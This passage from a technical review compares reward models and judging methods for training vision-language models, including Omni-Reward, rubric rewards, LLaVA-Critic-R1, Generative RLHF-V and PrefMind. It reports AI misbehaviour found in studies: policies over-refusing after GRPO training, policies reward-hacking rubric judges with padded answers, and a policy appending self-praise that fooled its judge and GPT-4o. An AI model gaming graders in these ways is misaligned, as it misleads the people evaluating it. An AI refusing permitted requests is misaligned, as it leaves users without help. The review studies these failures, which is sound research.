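In the earlier caption example, sighted and blind users wanted different levels of detail, and pooling their labels hid the difference. *Omni-Reward*, by Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), lets the user specify the criterion for scoring. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, including answering questions about images and generating images, video and sound. Each pair comes with a written criterion. For two poems about a photograph of cats, the criterion is which one describes the cats more vividly in its first stanza. Three annotators labelled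 every pair, and the team removed 23% of the original samples for poor criteria and another 15% for disagreements.

The training data combined 248,000 ordinary preference pairs with 69,000 that each came with a criterion. GPT-4o wrote each criterion to favour one of the two answers, and three other models checked that it did.

The main reward model takes the criterion $c$, prompt $x$ and answer $y$ as input and outputs a scalar score $r(c,x,y)$, which is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The same answer can therefore score high under one criterion and low under another. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, reasons about both answers before choosing one. On the seven tasks that both models support, with ties excluded, the scalar model averages 74.5% and the reasoning model 69.7%, compared with 76.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison between the two designs is not fair,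 because the models started from different networks and the reasoning model used only 3% of the training data.

Training on pairs with criteria mattered more. Without them, the scalar model's average over all nine tasks fell from 73.7% to 65.9%. Accuracy fell most for text answers to text prompts, from 85.8% to 62.3%. For image generation, it rose by a point, even though 17,000 of those pairs concerned generated images.

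Jin and colleagues also tested whether judges follow a criterion that goes against their own preference. They asked each judge to choose first without the criterion and then with it, and compared its accuracy on pairs where the first choice matched the criterion's label with its accuracy on pairs where it did not. Accuracy was 26.3 points lower on the conflicting pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that always repeated its first choice would show a drop of 100 points, so both judges mostly followed the criterion. Some of the drop may come from difficult pairs, on which a judge can misread the image both times. The test covered prompted general-purpose models, not the team's own reward models.

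None of these studies compares a rubric-based judge with a scalar model trained on exactly the same preferences. VisionReward comes close to doing so on HPDv2, an older set of image comparisons that supplied 24,000 of the pairs used to fit its weights. It scores 81.7% on HPDv2, slightly below the conventional scalar models HPSv2 (83.3%) and MPS (83.5%), even though it also learned from millions of answers that annotators gave to its questions.

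### Criteria that miss what matters

A model can't write a criterion about a detail it doesn't detect. In *RubiCap*, a detail that only one or two of the five models detect never reaches the rubric, even if it is correct. Requiring agreement removes one model's mistakes but keeps mistakes that most of the models share.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* offers some evidence that a rubric's usefulness depends on which model writes it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, accuracy on HPDv3 was 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with one written by Qwen3-VL-8B, and 79.2% with one written by Gemini itself. The weaker model's rubric improved accuracy about half as much as Gemini's.

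The paper's published rubric for text-to-image generation also shows the problem with a fixed list. Its ten themes include architecture, lighting, texture and anatomy, but none covers whether the image contains what the prompt requested. The judge sees the prompt and may check this anyway. The rubric also favours believable scenes without "surreal or impossible elements", which is the wrong standard when the prompt requests a melting clock.

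Writing a rubric for each prompt avoids this, but the rubric can still become outdated as the policy improves. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights its criteria in response to the policy's errors. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) updates its rubric model during training as a moving average of the policy. The rubric model therefore changes along with the policy, but because the two are so similar, it may miss the same errors.

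### Answers that meet only the letter of the list

A policy can also learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the purpose of the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this with text questions on medicine and science. They trained the same policy with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but three frontier models unanimously rejected.

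With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it did not grow, staying between 15% and 28%. On the untrained policy's medical answers, the weaker judge wrongly credited about 10% of criteria and the stronger one about 5%. Reinforcement learning thus turned a modest difference in judge accuracy into a large difference in reward quality.

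Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, inferred statements the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Limiting each criterion to a single claim should reduce the first problem. Yu and colleagues require this, and *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each visual claim separately.

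A better judge doesn't help when the rubric itself is unbalanced. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises another result from the same study. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims and met more of these criteria, but factual correctness and relevance declined.

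Rubrics for image captions have the same weakness. A rubric that rewards mentions of the dog, the sofa and the colour grey doesn't penalize a caption for adding a cat that isn't there, unless another criterion covers invented objects. The risk is greater in RubiCap, whose judge is a text-only model that can't check the photograph. Even so, its 7-billion-parameter policy received the lowest hallucination penalty in a blind comparison with larger models, perhaps because the rubrics also cover invented details in the policy's original captions.

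Developers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Rubric Dropout can't add missing criteria, so it would not by itself have fixed the lopsided medical and scientific rubrics.

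## Teaching the answering model to judge: LLaVA-Critic-R1 and PrefMind

Rubrics and written critiques are usually reduced to a score before the policy is trained on them. One proposed remedy is to train the policy itself to judge. A model that has learned why people reject a caption mentioning a cat that isn't in the image might then avoid the same kind of error in its own captions.

Skill at judging may not carry over to answering, because a model can do well at one and badly at the other on the same question. Zou and colleagues showed a judge a photograph of a park bench, a question about the park's name, and two answers. It picked the answer that gave a name, supposedly inscribed on the bench. Asked the question directly, the same model replied correctly that the photograph doesn't reveal the name. Here the ability to answer didn't carry over to judging, whereas the proposal needs a transfer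 from judging to answering.

### Preference labels as questions with known answers

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to judge answers, then tested it on ordinary tasks. They used about 40,000 existing comparisons, including pairs from VLFeedback and RLHF-V. Each had an image, a question, two answers, and a label from people or a GPT model. GPT had written a long explanation for every label, but the team discarded the explanations so that the model would not copy GPT's criteria.

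What remains is a multiple-choice question with a known answer: is the first response better, is the second better, or are they equally good? The model reasons and then chooses, and GRPO trains it with the reward

$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{preference}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}.$$

The first term is 1 if the choice matches the label, and the second is 1 if the output has the required layout. R1-Reward was also trained to judge through reinforcement learning, but its developers used it only to score other models' answers.

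To find out how much of any improvement came from reasoning before answering, the team added two controls. One simply prompted the untrained model to reason first. The other used the same training with only the format reward. These are the average scores, with the number of tests in brackets:

| Tests | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, reasoning first | Format reward only | Trained to judge |
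|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions (7) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning (9) | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts (4) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video (2) | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| All ordinary tests (22) | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Judging (2) | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.7% is a relative increase in an average that includes the two judging tests. On the 22 ordinary tests, the mean rose by 3.0 points. Reasoning before answering and the format reward account for about 0.6 points of that, which leaves about 2.4 points for learning to judge.

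Wang and colleagues think that comparing answers improved the model's vision because the model had to check which answer fitted the image. The perception scores support this, since they fell when the model reasoned before answering and rose after it practised judging. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would be a stronger test, because practice on image questions might help even with meaningless labels.

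Explanations were a poor substitute for practice. Fine-tuning the model instead on the same 40,000 pairs, with GPT's explanations included, gave a mean of 52.8 on the ordinary tests, below that of the untrained model, and raised its judging score by less than a point. This is some evidence against the view that labels fail mainly because they leave out the reasons.

Training the model to judge improved its scores on ordinary tests about as much as training it to answer. ThinkLite-VL-7B, which started from the same network and was trained on 70,000 questions with known answers, averages 56.7 on those tests. However, it scores only 57.2 on judging, so learning to answer made it a worse judge than the network it started from.

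Training ThinkLite-VL-7B further on the judging pairs raised its ordinary mean to 57.5. Training on the judging pairs first gave 56.5, and mixing the two kinds of data gave 55.5, though these differences are small for single runs. *JudgeRLVR* (2026), a study of text models, had more success with judging first. Its model learned to mark solutions as right or wrong before learning to write them. It scored 3.7 points higher on mathematics than a model trained only to write, and its answers were 42% shorter. The labels in that study recorded correctness, which may be more useful than preferences for learning to solve problems.

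The benefit was smaller for other starting models. Two versions of MiMo-VL, a stronger model of similar size, gained about 1 point on ordinary tests, judging by the published averages. Llama-3.2-11B gained 1.2 points on 20 tests.

The judging score and the ordinary score both rose for roughly the first 200 training steps. After that the judging score fluctuated, while the ordinary score peaked near step 350 and then fell. Wang and colleagues treat the shared rise as evidence that better judgement produces better answers, but training could have improved both skills without either helping the other.

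A model that can judge can also choose among its own answers. The team had the trained model write 128 answers to each question and compare them in a knockout tournament. These are the averages over five tests:

| Method of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 54.9 |
| Most common answer | 58.3 |
| Tournament judged by the untrained model | 59.4 |
| Tournament judged by the trained model | 64.0 |
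| A perfect judge | 93.9 |

The 4.6-point lead over the untrained judge is good evidence that the training improved judgement, but the tournament takes 127 comparisons per question. The perfect judge's score exaggerates the room for improvement, because 128 attempts at a multiple-choice question will usually include a lucky guess.

### A judge that works out its own principles

In *Generative RLHF-V*, published a few months earlier, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) kept the judge separate from the policy but trained it to state the principles behind a preference. For each pair of answers, the judge writes weighted criteria, analyses both answers and scores each from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge when it gives the preferred answer the higher score, and no reward depends on the criteria themselves.

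The policy then generates a group of answers, usually five. The judge compares them in pairs, as R1-Reward did in *BaseReward*, and each answer's reward is its average score. The paper's formula compares each pair in both orders, but the published code compares each pair only once.

The team trained four policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and tested them on seven benchmarks. The following gains, in points, are averages over the four policies calculated from the published scores:

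| Source of the reward | All seven tests | Without MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Untrained generative judge | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Judge fine-tuned on annotators' principles and scores | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Judge trained by reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 10.3 |

The paper's headline gains (18.1%, and 5.3% for the scalar baseline) differ from these averages. The last column matters because the scalar model's gain came almost entirely from MM-SafetyBench, which tests whether images can trick a model into giving harmful answers. A policy can raise a score like that by refusing more often. The judge trained by reinforcement learning also raised scores on the other tests. It did better than two judges that used the same kind of comparison, so its advantage can't come only from comparing answers in groups.

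Telling the judge the annotators' official principles made it less adaptable. It was more accurate on its own training dataset (83% against 79% without them) but 3 to 5 points less accurate on three others, and a policy trained with it did worse on all five helpfulness tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge without the official principles wrote criteria better suited to the answers it was judging.

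They also report reward hacking. When they trained both the judge and the policy for five passes over the data instead of two, the policy began appending long passages praising its own answer. The judge rewarded this, and so did GPT-4o, which graded the benchmark. After the team deleted the praise, the answers scored below those of a normally trained policy. The 3-billion-parameter captioning policy in *RubiCap* learned similar behavior from a judge that gave only a number, so asking the judge for principles and an analysis doesn't remove the problem.

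### One round of PrefMind

PrefMind, introduced in *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), teaches the policy to judge answers. It starts from two copies of the same Qwen3-VL model, a Generator that serves as the policy and a Critic that judges alongside it during training. Both learn from 39,369 preference pairs, of which 30,000 concern helpfulness and the rest pair a safe answer with an unsafe one.

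In one published example, the question is what period a picture shows, judging by its clothing and setting. The first answer names the American Revolutionary War. The second, which the label favours, gives a range from the mid-1700s to the early 1800s and adds that the exact date can't be determined from the picture.

1. **The Critic judges.** It sees the picture, the question and both answers, writes a short critique and picks one. Here it wrongly picks the first answer for being more precise.
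2. **The Generator judges and comments.** It reads the critique but not the Critic's choice. It objects that the wider range fits the evidence better and picks the second answer.
3. **The Critic revises.** It reads the comment, again without seeing the choice, and switches to the second answer.
4. **The Generator improves the preferred answer.** This step happens only if the Generator and the revised Critic both match the label. The Generator now suggests 1750 to 1800, points to the hats and cravats, and keeps the warning about the exact date.
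5. **The Critic compares the new answer with the old one.** The two appear in random order, and the Critic isn't told which is new. Its choice determines the Generator's reward for writing.

If either model is wrong after step 3, the pair goes into a queue for another attempt. Between 21% and 35% of these repeat attempts succeeded.

Each judgement earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Further adjustments apply when the discussion changes the Critic's mind. A recovery is a change from wrong to right, and a regression is a change from right to wrong:

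| Critic's first choice | Generator's choice | Critic's revised choice | Generator's reward | Reward for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (recovery) | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right (recovery) | −1 | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | Wrong (regression) | −1 | −2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (regression) | −1 | −2 |

The Critic's first judgement receives only its own reward of +1 or −1. Every pair also appears in both orders, and a judgement that is correct in both receives an extra +1. An output in the wrong format receives −1.5.

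In a regression, the Generator gets −1 even if its own choice was right, which discourages comments that mislead the Critic. But the rewards depend only on the choices. In another published example, both answers list questions that an archaeologist might ask about a ruin. The revised Critic prefers the second because it is supposedly tied to visible features, although the paper's commentary describes both answers as largely generic. Because the choice matches the label, the Critic gets the same reward for this doubtful reason as it would for a sound one.

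The Generator's training loss combines its two jobs:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{judging}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{writing}}, \qquad \beta = 0.75.$$

PrefMind adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each pair yields only one new answer, so PrefMind can't average rewards over a group as GRPO does. Instead, it compares each reward with a running average of past rewards for the same kind of step.

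Three quarters of the loss therefore still depends on a separate model's verdict, which contains no more detail than a preference label. The new element is that the Generator is also trained to judge and is given the discussion when it writes. After training, it answers alone, without a discussion or a preferred answer to improve.

### Results at three model sizes

The team compared PrefMind with other methods that started from models of the same size and used the same preference pairs. These are the changes in the average of eight benchmark scores:

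| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +3.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| MM-DPO | −0.3 | −3.6 | +0.7 |
| PPO | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| GRPO | +4.3 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Generative RLHF-V | −0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| PrefMind | +2.4 | +2.4 | +3.5 |

PrefMind has the largest gain at 4B and 8B, but GRPO and DPO do better at 2B. The team suggests that a small model may not be able to interpret preferences well enough to use them.

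GRPO's poor average at 4B comes from a single test. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced this test, known as SIUO, which pairs a harmless image with a harmless request that are dangerous together. An example is a view from a rooftop with a request to encourage someone to explore new worlds. SIUO measures safety and effectiveness separately, because a model can be safe by refusing everything. These are the 4B results in percent:

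| Method | Safe | Effective | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.7 | 92.2 | 40.7 |
| PPO | 50.3 | 88.0 | 43.1 |
| GRPO | 70.7 | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| PrefMind | 50.3 | 89.2 | 43.7 |

GRPO made the model much safer but much less useful, which suggests that it learned to refuse too broadly. PrefMind avoided this problem. PPO also avoided it while using a scalar reward, so a scalar reward doesn't always cause it.

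The eight-score average includes only the "both" column from SIUO. Excluding that column reverses the ranking at 4B, where GRPO gains an average of 4.0 points on the other seven scores and PrefMind gains 2.3. Most of GRPO's lead comes from MM-SafetyBench, where broad refusals may have raised its score too. Excluding both SIUO and MM-SafetyBench, PrefMind gains 1.9 points and GRPO 1.7. PrefMind's advantage over GRPO at this size is therefore mainly that it kept the model useful on one kind of request. At 8B the advantage is broader, since GRPO also lowered scores for conversation and general visual skills.

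### Better judges without better answers

PrefMind did make the Generator a better judge at every size, by 3 to 8 points. These are preference accuracies averaged over seven sets of comparisons:

| Judge | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.4 | 69.3 | 68.0 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.8 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| Generative RLHF-V's judge | 63.3 | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| PrefMind's Generator | 64.5 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
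| PrefMind's Critic | 73.2 | 76.9 | 72.2 |

The scalar reward model, the simplest of the trained judges, is the most accurate at 4B and 8B. The paper also reports higher preference accuracy for PPO and GRPO than for PrefMind at 4B, probably because both used this scalar model. If so, the same reward model produced a gain of 1.1 points with one algorithm and a loss of 0.4 points with the other, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. Low reward variance could also slow learning from an accurate reward model, but the paper doesn't report the spread of the model's scores.

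Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used reward models to choose among a policy's answers, as did Shang and colleagues when they trained text policies. PrefMind adds a different kind of evidence, because its mismatch is between judging and answering within the policy itself. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.5, which gives judging more weight, raised the 4B Generator's accuracy during training by 1.5 points but reduced the improvement in its answers.

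Another variant had the Generator answer each question directly, without seeing the discussion or the preferred answer. At 8B, this Generator judged better than the full version's (76.3% against 72.8%), but its answers improved less (1.8 points against 3.5). At 4B, its answers improved almost as much as the full version's (2.1 points against 2.4). Reading the discussion while writing may matter more for the larger model, but the full version's Generator also saw the preferred answer, which may explain some of the difference.

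A version in which one 4B model played both roles challenges PrefMind's premise most directly. It judged almost as well as the two separate models, scoring 72.5% as Generator and 74.8% as Critic, but its answers improved by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the separate models. If understanding preferences were enough to improve a model's answers, this version should have done much better. The team concludes that the two roles need to specialise. Another possible explanation is that a model judges its own rewritten answers poorly, which would weaken the reward for writing.

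During training, the 4B Critic's judgements were less accurate on average after the discussion than before it, so the Generator's comments led it to change correct choices to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The discussion did correct some mistakes, as in the example about the historical picture, but the paper's four examples were selected to illustrate such corrections.

### GPT-4.1 as grader and unequal computation

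GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks that needed a model's judgement, using the same instructions for every method. That makes the comparison consistent, but a method could still score higher by producing answers that suit the grader's biases, as self-praising answers did with GPT-4o in Generative RLHF-V. PrefMind asks for new answers no longer than the old ones, which limits padding but may not remove this problem. In Zou and colleagues' park bench study, GPT-4o's bias towards informative answers caused an accuracy gap of 59 points, which fell only to 45 when the answers were made equal in length.

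Model graders for SIUO agree with people fairly well. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* reports 82% agreement on safety and 80% on effectiveness for GPT-4V, and *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) reports 85% accuracy for GPT-4o. Errors at that rate can't explain GRPO's fall in effectiveness from 92.2 to 24.0. But they could easily hide or create PrefMind's gain over the untrained 4B model, which is five more answers out of 167 that are both safe and effective.

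Other test sets are small too. More than a third of PrefMind's average gain at 4B comes from LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), which has 60 questions. The paper reports results from one random seed, without error margins, so differences of a point or two between methods are uncertain.

The methods used the same preference pairs but may have used different amounts of computation. PrefMind trains two full models and normally generates six judgements per pair, three in each order, before it improves an answer. Retrying failed pairs can raise the number of updates from 154 to 192. The paper lists training settings for PrefMind but not for the methods it was compared with, so it's hard to tell whether GRPO needed a stronger penalty against drifting into refusals.

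Generative RLHF-V shows how much the setting can affect a method's gains. On the six tests that both papers used, its developers improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B by an average of 10.4 points. When Zou and colleagues applied it to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B with similar preference data, the average gain was 1.4 points. The newer model had less room to improve because it started from higher scores on most of these tests, but different tuning may also have contributed. A fairer test of PrefMind would give every method the same amount of computation, tune each one separately, and have people compare the answers.
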